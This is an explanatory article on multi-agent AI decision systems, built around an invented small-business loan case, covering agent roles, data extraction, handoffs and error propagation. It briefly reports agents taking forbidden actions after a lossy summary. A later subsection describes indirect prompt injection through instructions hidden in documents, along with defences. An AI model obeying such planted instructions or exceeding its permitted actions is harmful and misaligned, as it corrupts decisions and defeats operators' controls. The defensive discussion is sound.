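# Multi-agent architectures in AI decision systems: how agents that process data, generate decisions and coordinate work together, fail and are overseen

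## The three kinds of agent and how they fit together

A multi-agent decision system is software in which two or more agents exchange messages or share data to reach a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or how to rate a company's debt. An agent is a program that pursues an assigned goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and seeing the result. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. The agents do three kinds of work: some prepare data, some use the data to make a decision, and some divide the task among the others and combine the results.

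This division of labour predates language models. In *Distributed Intelligent Agents*, Sycara, Decker and colleagues (1996) described RETSINA, a set of reusable components they were using to build systems for organisational decision making and financial portfolio management. Its information agents gave access to scattered data sources, its task agents made plans and carried them out by querying other agents, and its interface agents took users' requests and delivered the results. The task agents thus both made decisions and coordinated other agents, as is still common.

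### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how a model uses a tool. The model writes a call, naming a function and the values to give it, and the surrounding software, which holds the passwords, connections and code, executes that call. The software can then place the result in the model's context, which is the text and data available to the model when it produces its next output. For example, when a model "reads a bank statement", it writes a request for the file and another program fetches it.

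The model is only one part of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the others. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools let the agent search, calculate, write to a database or make a payment. Controls restrict what the agent may see and do, and a log records its actions. Changing any of these parts changes the agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory.

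The parts work together in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks each turn of the loop into steps. The agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant memories, proposes an action, has the proposal checked, and executes the version that passes. This changes both the environment and the memory, which the agent uses in the next turn. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

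An ordinary program would have handled that hotel bill only if a programmer had foreseen it. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes older underwriting software that worked this way, using if-then trees, linear scorecards and expert systems that replicated a human procedure. A single call to a language model can handle an unforeseen document, but it produces one answer and stops, without using the result to decide what to do next. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the last result and decides how many steps to take, which makes the agent more adaptable than a script but harder to predict.

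IMDA notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. Weber applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, whether or not it runs in a loop, so a "five-agent system" may contain several components that each make only one model call. The use of "agentic AI" also varies. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves the phrase for several coordinated agents, while IMDA also applies it to systems with one agent.

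### The loan case

In an invented example, a small business applies for a loan from a lender that runs four agents. An extractor reads the applicant's accounts and finds a yearly cash flow of $180,000 and yearly debt payments of $150,000. An analyst divides the cash flow by the debt payments to get a debt service coverage ratio of 1.20, meaning the business takes in $1.20 for every dollar it owes that year. The lender's policy requires 1.25. A recommender proposes one of three outcomes: approve, decline or refer. "Refer" is an escalation, in which the agents pass a case to a person for closer study. A coordinator runs the sequence, and a human credit officer has final authority.

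The applicant misses the requirement narrowly. With debt payments of $150,000 it would need a cash flow of $187,500, so it is $7,500 short.

These figures are realistic. The US Small Business Administration, or SBA (2026), also measures coverage by dividing operating cash flow by debt service, and it requires at least 1.10 on the small loans in its 7(a) programme. Hoeksema's *Cash Flow Requirements for an SBA Loan* reports that the rulebook in force since October 2026 requires 1.25 for a first business acquisition and 1.15 for an expansion by purchase. A ratio of 1.20 would meet two of these thresholds and miss the third. The acquisition test also uses earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation as the numerator instead of operating cash flow. Somebody therefore has to tell the extractor which "cash flow" to look for, and that choice can change whether an applicant meets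 the threshold before any agent has made what looks like a decision.

### Three roles, defined by input, output and authority

| Role | Input | Output | Authority | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-processing agent | Raw material: documents, databases, web pages | Facts, measurements and summaries that other agents can use | May read sources and record findings; may not choose the outcome | Extractor, analyst |
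| Decision-generating agent | Prepared information and the criteria for judging it | A choice, a ranking or a recommendation | May propose; may commit the organisation only if the organisation has granted that power | Recommender |
| Coordinator | The whole task, then the other agents' results | Assignments, a combined result, a decision to stop | May assign, repeat and halt work; may overrule another agent only if the designers allow it | Coordinator |

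Many sources call the coordinator an "orchestrator". A handoff occurs when one agent passes a result or a task to another. The loan case has several handoffs, starting when the extractor passes on its two figures.

The authority column shows a practical reason for a lender to keep the roles apart. IMDA observes that when agents specialise, their owner can set each one's tools and permissions separately, whereas a single agent would need access to everything. The extractor can open bank statements but cannot write to the applicant, and the recommender can see the ratio and the policy without access to the bank account.

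The roles are functions, though, and need not match the programs one to one. Weber describes a continuum from agents that do one narrow job to agents that choose among many. *PC-Agent* (2025), a system for operating a desktop computer, has a component named the Decision Agent that observes the screen and then selects the next mouse or keyboard action, which the software carries out directly. Its work therefore runs from perception through decision to execution.

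Fixed code can fill a role too. Dividing 180,000 by 150,000 doesn't require a language model, and a few lines of ordinary code will do it the same way every time. Code can also coordinate the other agents if the extractor always runs before the analyst and the analyst before the recommender, because a script can run them in that order, including any branches. Weber calls this a workflow and contrasts it with systems in which a model plans the steps as it goes. According to IMDA, most agent systems in companies combine deterministic rules with some autonomy.

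The agents in a working system may not divide neatly into the three kinds. *CreditXAI* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit-rating system with four layers, for data processing, analysis, decision and supervision. The data layer standardises financial statements, splits annual reports into sections and converts each section into numerical form, but none of the system's seven agents works there. The analysis layer has separate agents for business, financial and governance risk. Each returns a rating as well as an analysis, so each already does some of the deciding, and the governance agent can also recommend an adjustment to the combined rating. The "Comprehensive Rating Agent" is a formula that takes a weighted average of the business and financial scores, giving business risk the larger weight when the two are far apart. A chief analyst agent then produces the final rating,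 another agent writes the report, and a supervisory agent monitors what passes between the agents.

All seven agents run on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they differ in what they receive and what they must return. In a test against ratings from the major agencies, the chief analyst was right in 72.6% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the best earlier model. But the earlier model was a different kind of neural network, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work among agents.

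### A formal description

The same structure has a compact notation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents. In the loan case it has four members: coordinator, extractor, analyst and recommender.

E is the environment the agents share, meaning everything they can observe or act on. Here it includes the applicant's accounts, the lender's policy and the loan file.

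C is the communication topology, a list of which agents can send messages to which others. If every message in the loan case passes through the coordinator, C contains three links, and the extractor cannot message the recommender directly. If all four agents could message one another, C would contain six links. With ten agents, the two arrangements would have nine and 45 links respectively. Kim and colleagues call the hub pattern centralised and the all-to-all pattern decentralised. They add an independent pattern, in which agents only submit results to an aggregator, and a hybrid pattern with a hub and some direct links.

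Ω (omega) is the coordination policy, which Kim and colleagues call the "orchestration policy". It determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether the coordinator can override them, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when the work ends. The lender's Ω might be to run the three workers in order, send the extractor back once if a figure is missing, and stop when a proposal is in the file. Kim and colleagues distinguish this strategic direction from C, the passing of messages. The two are easy to confuse, but a system can have plenty of communication without anyone directing the work.

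Each agent in A has an inner structure that matches the loop. It has a reasoning policy (usually the language model), a set of possible actions (its tools and the values it may give them), a memory, and a decision function π that maps what has happened so far to the next action. If hₜ is the agent's history at step t, one turn of the loop is:

αₜ = π(hₜ)
oₜ = E(αₜ)
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The agent picks an action α based on its history, the environment returns an observation o, and the software appends both to the history (⊕ means "append"). A model can take in only so much text, so once the history outgrows that limit, the software has to cut something, and the agent makes its later choices without it.

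The notation also covers a single agent, in which case A has one member and no messages pass between agents. On some tasks, a single agent does better than a team.

S has no symbol for the credit officer, so one would have to fit the officer into the environment or the coordination policy. Its four symbols also don't show which agent prepares data and which decides, since Kim and colleagues treat specialisation as a separate dimension of design. Two systems could therefore share a topology but have different agents make the decision.

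### Four functions of automation

An older model from research on human operators helps with both gaps. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out.

The loan agents map onto this list fairly well. The extractor acquires information and the analyst analyses it, so the data-processing role spans two of the four functions. The recommender works on selection. The credit officer, not an agent, carries out the decision. The coordinator has no function on the list because it manages the handoffs between functions. Coordination does appear in the model as a drawback of automation, which the three researchers warned can impose new coordination demands on the human operator.

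Their more useful idea is that a designer can set the level of automation separately for each function, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The lender has almost fully automated acquisition and analysis, partly automated selection, and left execution to a person, so no single level describes the whole loan system. Parasuraman and colleagues would choose each level mainly by its effect on human performance, with secondary criteria that include how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A credit officer who used to read accounts now reads a proposal based on an agent's reading of them, which calls for different skills.

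### Recommending and acting

The last of the four functions separates systems that recommend from systems that act. A recommending system stops at a proposal, and a person decides whether to carry it out. An acting system changes something outside itself, for example by paying out a loan or sending a refusal.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can choose how to pursue its goal. People often confuse the two. An agent that plans a long investigation for itself but can only read files has more autonomy than one that follows a rigid procedure ending in a transfer of money, but the second agent can do more damage.

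Xu ranks actions from low-risk, read-only queries to irreversible ones such as payments, and describes agents that require more evidence or human confirmation before taking an irreversible action. At the lowest level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user makes most of the decisions and the agent acts only when the user invokes it.

The two kinds of system differ very little in their engineering. Adding a tool that issues approval letters would turn the recommender into an agent that grants loans, with no change to its model, instructions or reasoning. The lender in the example gives none of the four agents that tool, and only the credit officer can issue an approval.

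## How data-processing agents prepare information

In the loan case, the recommender works from what the extractor and the analyst pass on, so its proposal can only be as good as the information they prepare. Preparation includes every step from finding documents to handing over results, and at most steps the designer has to choose between fixed code and a language model.

### Finding the sources

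A script should fetch a document when the lender knows which one it needs and where to get it, since requesting twelve monthly statements from a bank takes no judgement. A language model is more useful for noticing that a document is missing. If an applicant writes that the business "refinanced its ovens last spring", there is probably a loan agreement that no standard checklist would include.

*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* tested this kind of search on 635 invented applications for small-business insurance. One design searched the insurer's rulebook once for each application. Another used three agents, one of which worked out what was missing and then looked for it in the rulebook or in outside data. Most of the benefit of the three-agent design came from recognising when the search had failed. Where no source held the missing fact and the right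 answer was to refer the application to a person, it decided correctly in 84.3% of cases, against 53.5% for the single search. Where the outside data held the fact, the figures were 88.2% and 85.8%. The researchers wrote these cases to exercise the steps that the three agents perform, so the difference might be smaller on real applications.

### Extracting values

Extraction code usually looks for patterns, such as a number that follows the words "cash and cash equivalents". Nair and Shraga (2026), in *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, compared such patterns with language models on the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An answer counted only if the amount, year and scope (the whole group or one part of it) were all correct. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share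 of true values found. On cash holdings, the patterns scored 4.9% and the best model scored 83.3%. On credit facilities, which companies describe in dense legal prose, the best model scored 42.1%. The cash test had only 47 passages. The models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

Al Hilmi, Khare and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular PDF Information Extraction with Local LLMs and Layout-Aware Parsing*, got nearly the opposite result. A conventional table parser handled 851 of 860 student registration forms almost perfectly, in under a second each. A language model processed the other nine in roughly 30 seconds each on a laptop. Layout probably explains the difference. The forms were single pages with a clear table, whereas companies vary their tables and wording and may put a figure in a footnote. A lender could use a parser for statements from the large banks and a language model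 for loan contracts, letters and whatever the parser fails to read.

The choice can also vary within one document. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) studied how Germany's central bank could check whether securities qualify as collateral. An older extractor, trained on hand-marked examples, did best on currency, principal amount and type of instrument. Language models did better on repayment terms and other complicated wording, and raised accuracy on whole documents from 60% to as much as 84%. Ordinary Python code then combined the findings into the final verdict.

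Code should check extracted numbers, whichever tool reads them. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) points out that government budget tables allow such a check because their columns must add up to the reported totals. Language models also need a check for invented text. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a model that occasionally made up wording when extracting facts from court opinions, until the researchers added a step that verified its output against the source. Both checks can still miss errors, such as a figure quoted accurately from the wrong year's column.

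### Reconciling formats and duplicates

The extractor may now have "180" from a table headed "in thousands" and "$180,000.00" from a tax return. Converting one to the other is arithmetic, so code should do it, though a model can write that code. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation, contrasts having a model rewrite every value, which becomes expensive at scale, with having it write a reusable program once. *TabClean* (2026) uses the second approach. It first reads every value as text, because software that guesses types can corrupt data without warning, for example by turning account number 00417 into 417.

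Duplicates are harder to handle. The applicant's equipment loan might appear in the accounts under the lender's trading name and in a credit report under its parent company's name, and counting it twice would inflate the debt payments. A language model can often tell that two such entries match, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Ten thousand records make about 50 million pairs, and *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) puts the cost of matching by language model at hundreds of dollars per million pairs. The paper's system instead has the model label a sample of pairs, then trains a small, cheap matcher on those labels. Sparse records can still cause separate businesses to be merged. An entry containing only the name "Sakura Sushi" can match restaurants in two cities, so the system requires more confidence when a record has few completed fields.

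For one loan file with a few dozen entries, the cost hardly matters, so the lender could let the model compare the entries and send doubtful matches to a person.

### Measuring with specialist models

Unlike the analyst's ratio, some measurements need a specialist model, trained for a single kind of input such as a heart trace or a body scan. A general language model can describe the input fluently and still get the quantity wrong. *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* (Muneer, Saad and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI for scans that measure how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. It warns that a generated report may correctly mention a tumour but misstate its uptake or size. In one benchmark it cites, the best of 30 general and medical models scored 26.8% on a combined measure of report quality, slightly below the 27.5% for a fixed template.

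Muneer and colleagues favour a language model that calls separate measuring tools, each with its own version number, validation record and failure checks. A hospital can then test or replace one tool without changing the others, but the tools can still be inaccurate. In a small pilot of such a system, the agent found every primary tumour but wrongly flagged most of the healthy cases when assessing lymph nodes (specificity 39.4%).

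### Weighting and fusing specialist findings

When several specialists examine one case, the system needs a way to weight their findings. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for this in a system called HetMedAgent. One specialist interprets heart ultrasound reports and another interprets images of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each returns a written finding and a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1.

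The system then measures how far each finding disagrees with the others. It converts the findings into lists of numbers, eᵢ, that represent their meaning, and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With k specialists, the conflict score of specialist i is

δᵢ = 1 − [1/(k − 1)] × Σ over j ≠ i of [1 + sim(eᵢ, eⱼ)]/2

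Its weight rises with confidence and falls with conflict. The published formula is softmax(log cᵢ + log(1 − δᵢ)), which simplifies to

wᵢ = cᵢ(1 − δᵢ) / Σⱼ cⱼ(1 − δⱼ)

Suppose three specialists have confidences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The first two specialists' findings have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the third's. The conflict scores are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, and the weights are about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31. The most confident specialist gets the least weight because its finding differs from the other two. This is useful if that specialist is wrong, but harmful if it has detected something the others can't.

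HetMedAgent writes the weights beside the findings in the prompt of a general model (GPT-4o in the main test), which reasons over both to produce a recommendation. The researchers chose this instead of using the weights in a final calculation because the findings are prose about different aspects of the heart, with no common set of labels over which to multiply probabilities.

The evaluation covered 613 heart cases and three tasks: estimating the risk of admission, its cause and its severity. AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 0.671. Adding the ultrasound specialist raised this to 0.752, and adding both specialists raised it to 0.798. Weighting the findings by the formula, rather than equally, improved AUROC by 2.1% and F1 by 2.4% on average, so most of the gain came from adding the specialists.

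The test also provides little evidence about the conflict term, because it used only two specialists. Each disagrees with the other by the same amount, so the term cancels and the weights reduce to c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The measured gain from weighting therefore comes from confidence alone. The paper leaves tests with more than two specialists to future work.

HetMedAgent computes a specialist's confidence from the probabilities the specialist assigned to each piece of text it generated, so the score measures how predictable the wording was. The researchers acknowledge that a specialist can be fluent and still be wrong. They suggest calibrating each specialist, which means adjusting its scores against known outcomes until findings with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

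### Summarising

Code can cut or copy text, but condensing forty pages into one requires a language model. The summaries tend to keep facts but lose their qualifications. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models compress short workplace exchanges into 25 words and graded how well each item survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for intact. Facts needed for the next task scored 0.997 with GPT-5-mini and 0.972 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Hedges such as "not confirmed" scored 0.48 and 0.38. Notes about whose information it was, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored 0.29 and 0.08. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a related fault in which a chain of agents presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

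Information is lost when agents summarise other agents' summaries. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small games with hidden rules and compared one agent that played eight rounds with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from its predecessor. After eight rounds, the chain had typically learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

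Liu then varied one thing at a time. Giving each new agent the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents did not itself cause it. Keeping the 300-character limit but letting each writer consult the full record recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the games where they had lost most. For a weaker model, it recovered 40%. Asking writers to list confirmed, excluded and open points did not help. The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size carry over to real work. But there is a simple remedy, which is to keep the original documents and write every new summary from them instead of from the last summary.

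### The handoff record

For a figure that a decision depends on, the safest handoff is a record with fixed fields. The German central bank study gives a small example, in which each extracted item carries a standardised value, the value as printed, an exact quotation and the name of the source. A fuller record for the loan applicant's cash flow might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Operating cash flow, as the lender's policy defines it |
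| Value | 180,000 |
| Unit | US dollars per year |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Source passage | Annual accounts 2025, page 7, table in thousands of dollars: "Net cash from operations 180" |
| Date of extraction | 16 November 2026 |
| Method | Table parser read the figure; code multiplied it by 1,000 |
| Confidence | High that the figure matches the page, since the column adds up. Unknown whether the accounts are right, since they are unaudited |
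| Unresolved conflicts | Bank statements for the same year suggest 189,000; cause of the difference unknown |
| Permitted use | This credit decision only |

The source, date and method make up the figure's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. The credit officer can use this record to check the figure on page 7.

A prose summary of the same work might read: "The business has a healthy cash flow of about $180,000 a year, which covers its debt payments." This is defensible, but it omits the figure's year, definition and source, and the fact that the accounts are unaudited. It also omits the conflict with the bank statements, which matters because $189,000 would give a ratio of 1.26 and meet the lender's requirement of 1.25. Calling the cash flow "healthy" is a judgement, and the lender had assigned that judgement to the recommender.

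The evidence for fixed fields is mixed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini preserved fewer qualifications when asked for a structured format than when asked for free text, while DeepSeek preserved more. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents took no forbidden actions in 72 runs after a compression that kept the fields intact, but took them in 30.8% of 120 runs after an "ownership summary".

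The content of the fields seems to matter more than their presence. In another test, Wang, Goyal and colleagues themselves filled in a field stating who was allowed to see each fact, and the two main models leaked nothing in 48 attempts each. When the researchers reversed the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48. A form therefore needs a gate, a check that a record must pass before the next agent may use it. Code can reject a record with no source passage or unit, but a person may have to judge whether the entries are right. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, an engineer approves both the problem specification and the plan before the next agent uses them.

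### Sources that are wrong or dishonest

An agent can record a statement accurately even when the statement is false. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem, in which a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It depended on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

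The researchers compared the listener with two baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" discards a scout's reports once contradictions with two other scouts show that it is lying. As the rate of lying rose, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing task stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and perfect detection, and the models' ranking held across four scenarios.

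The second baseline is a mechanical rule, so a lender could run something like it in code alongside the model. The rule works only if the sources overlap and are independent. Accounts and a tax return prepared by the same bookkeeper may agree and both be wrong, but the extractor can compare them with a statement obtained directly from the bank.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An incoming document can also contain instructions that the agent reading it may follow as though the lender had written them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot always tell them apart. The planted instructions can be invisible to a person reading the document, and the risk grows with the number of outside files and web pages the agent opens.

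Separating data from instructions reduces the risk. The software can label document text as material to analyse and tell the model to ignore any commands in it, but this still relies on the model to comply. In a stronger separation, only the extractor reads raw documents, and it can pass on only fields of a fixed type. A field that accepts only a number, for example, cannot carry a command to the recommender. Because the source passage is free text and could carry one, the lender might send the recommender only a page reference and show the quotation to the credit officer.

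Narrow permissions limit the damage when separation fails. The lender's extractor has no tool for sending messages, opening other customers' files or approving loans, so a hidden instruction cannot make it do those things. The instruction could still make it report a false figure, which is a reason to have separate code check each value against the page it supposedly came from.

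## How an error in the data reaches the decision

Suppose the lender's extractor makes a single mistake. The applicant's accounts show two years side by side, and the extractor takes the cash flow from the previous year's column, recording $190,000 instead of $180,000. Every later agent does its job correctly.

| Step | With the correct figure | With the misread figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | $180,000 | $190,000 |
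| Coverage ratio | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Written assessment | "Cash flow falls slightly short of the required cover" | "Cash flow covers the debt payments with room to spare" |
| Proposal | Refer | Approve |

The mistake gets harder to find at each step. Anyone can compare the $190,000 cash flow with page 7 of the accounts. To check the ratio, a reader has to work back to the cash flow, and because of rounding, 1.27 could come from any cash flow from $189,750 to $191,250. The assessment contains no number, and "approve" could come from any cash flow of $187,500 or more.

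The 5.6% error changed the outcome because the applicant's ratio was close to the lender's threshold of 1.25. If the true cash flow had been $300,000, the same $10,000 error would have raised the ratio from 2.00 to 2.07 and left the outcome unchanged.

The lender's existing checks could miss this mistake because the figure appears on page 7 and the previous year's column adds up. The bank statements even seem to confirm the misread figure. They suggest $189,000, which differs from the correct figure by $9,000 but from the misread one by only $1,000.

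Current models often attach the wrong meaning to a correct number. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 540 questions about company filings. The models rarely miscopied a number. Depending on the model, 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims had the right digits and arithmetic but misstated what the number meant. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares in a company, but 256 was one firm's stake. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

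Arithmetic errors are a much smaller problem than data errors. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) reports where the first error occurred in each of 300 failed attempts to calculate financial indicators. It was in the data 87.7% of the time and in the calculation 2.6% of the time.

### The compounding rule

A common rule of thumb for how errors add up over a process is that n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ, if each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent. Ten steps that are each 98% reliable all succeed about 82% of the time, and twenty such steps about 67% of the time.

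Real errors are rarely independent. If ten steps are each right 98% of the time, the chance that all succeed ranges from 80%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 98%, if they always fail together. In the loan case, the steps tend to fail together. If the extractor misreads 2% of files and nothing else goes wrong, the cash flow, the ratio and the assessment are each right 98% of the time, and the chance that all three are right is also 98%. Multiplying the three rates gives 94% because it counts the same mistake three times.

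*StateGuard* (2026) measured how much errors depend on earlier errors in agents that analyse data. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the error rate was about 60 percentage points higher for steps that relied on a wrong earlier step than for steps that did not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that when steps tend to succeed together, multiplying their average success rates understates the chance that the whole process succeeds. The correct calculation multiplies each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

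The difference can be large. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked tasks that involved calling other software. With two chains that no model completed left out, the rule predicted that 41.4% of runs on the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. One likely reason is that a model that completes the early tasks in a given setting tends to complete the later ones. Another is that the grader checked only the last task and the earlier results it depended on, so some mistakes did not count. This second reason is partly due to the test's design, though a lender's threshold also makes some mistakes harmless.

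The rule can also be too optimistic, because it assumes a constant error rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. A lender can use the 82% as a first guess but needs to test whole runs to learn the real figure.

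### The snowball experiment

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors through a pipeline much like the lender's. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer could not consult the filings.

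The two researchers ran 140 financial questions through the pipeline and planted 346 errors in the researcher agent's output. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. They then looked for the errors at every stage with two detectors. GPT-4o judged whether a claim looked suspicious, without access to sources, and ordinary code compared numbers with known correct values.

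| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number-matching code | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most between the researcher and the analyst, where printed figures became calculated ones. The reviewer made little difference. By the end, 23.7% of the errors could not be found by either detector.

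A better model catches more of the errors, but not all of them. Singh and Pawar had four other models look for the errors at the first stage, where the errors are easiest to see. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of them. Models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a figure for a large company's costs can be 13% too high and still look plausible.

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, now running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The check and the gates all used the same number-matching code.

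| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing, but the gates also passed corrections to the next agent, while the end check could only detect errors because no agent was left to fix them. The number-matching code had still found 67.1% of errors in the final output of the first experiment, so an end check that could send a report back might do much better than 58.4%.

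### Why the product misses

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting survival. They call the share of errors that a gate fails to catch its escape probability, and measured 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% at the three gates. Multiplying these gives the predicted survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The predicted survival rate is 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors the gates missed because of rounding, unit conversion or a change of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". However, the measured escape probabilities should already include such misses.

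Like the compounding rule, the formula assumes independence, and the paper's own counts show that this assumption fails. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. If the gates were independent, the other two should have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught five. All three gates used the same code, so an error that got past one was likely to get past the others.

This left 80 errors that no gate caught, yet only 56 errors remained in the final reports. At least 24 of the uncaught errors must therefore have disappeared, probably because a later agent left out the incorrect figure. Some errors that a gate caught may have remained, because agents did not always apply the corrections. The formula has no term for either event, so it is a poor guide to how many gates a pipeline needs.

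### The limits of the experiment

The results come from one linear pipeline for numerical finance, run on small models that were already dated by late 2026. The agents passed free text to one another, and Singh and Pawar did not test a record with fixed fields, which might prevent some of the loss. They changed dollar amounts by at least 15%, so they did not test errors as small as the 5.6% error in the loan applicant's figure.

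The gates also had an answer key, which a lender doesn't have when it reads a new applicant's accounts. The lender's gate must instead compare the figure with the page, a second reading or another document. A gate that compares only digits would pass most of the failing claims that Zhu and colleagues found.

The gates also lowered the quality score, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93. In about a third of the cases they caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without supplying the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value directly. They also point out that the score measured internal consistency, so a consistent report built on a false figure could score well. For a loan decision, a missing cash flow figure is much safer than a wrong one, because the lender can refer any file with a gap to the credit officer.

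### When later agents repair an error

Errors do not always get worse as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each output from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

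Part of this fall reflects which model came last. The published averages match an arrangement in which GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B, the lowest-scoring of the three models, always went third. The researchers also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, so later agents do seem to remove some errors.

They also remove some good information, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next and found that 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% remained false and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted another 11.4%, which lowers the error score without supplying the right answer.

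Unlike the agents in the snowball pipeline, each agent in these chains received the original question and all the earlier outputs. A model may also have learned enough about photosynthesis in training to correct a mistake unaided, whereas no model learns a small business's cash flow that way.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested whether later agents recover better from an early error when they can see the original problem. They planted a wrong result in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline that solved arithmetic word problems. When each later agent saw only the previous agent's output, three of the four models kept 23% to 37% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When all the later agents could also see the problem, the same models kept 69% to 71%. The fault did not measurably reduce the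 fourth model's accuracy.

Almost all the benefit came from showing the problem to the agent directly after the fault. The content mattered too, since a version with the words blanked out did not help. Passing along the full message history was a poor substitute because the history included the fault.

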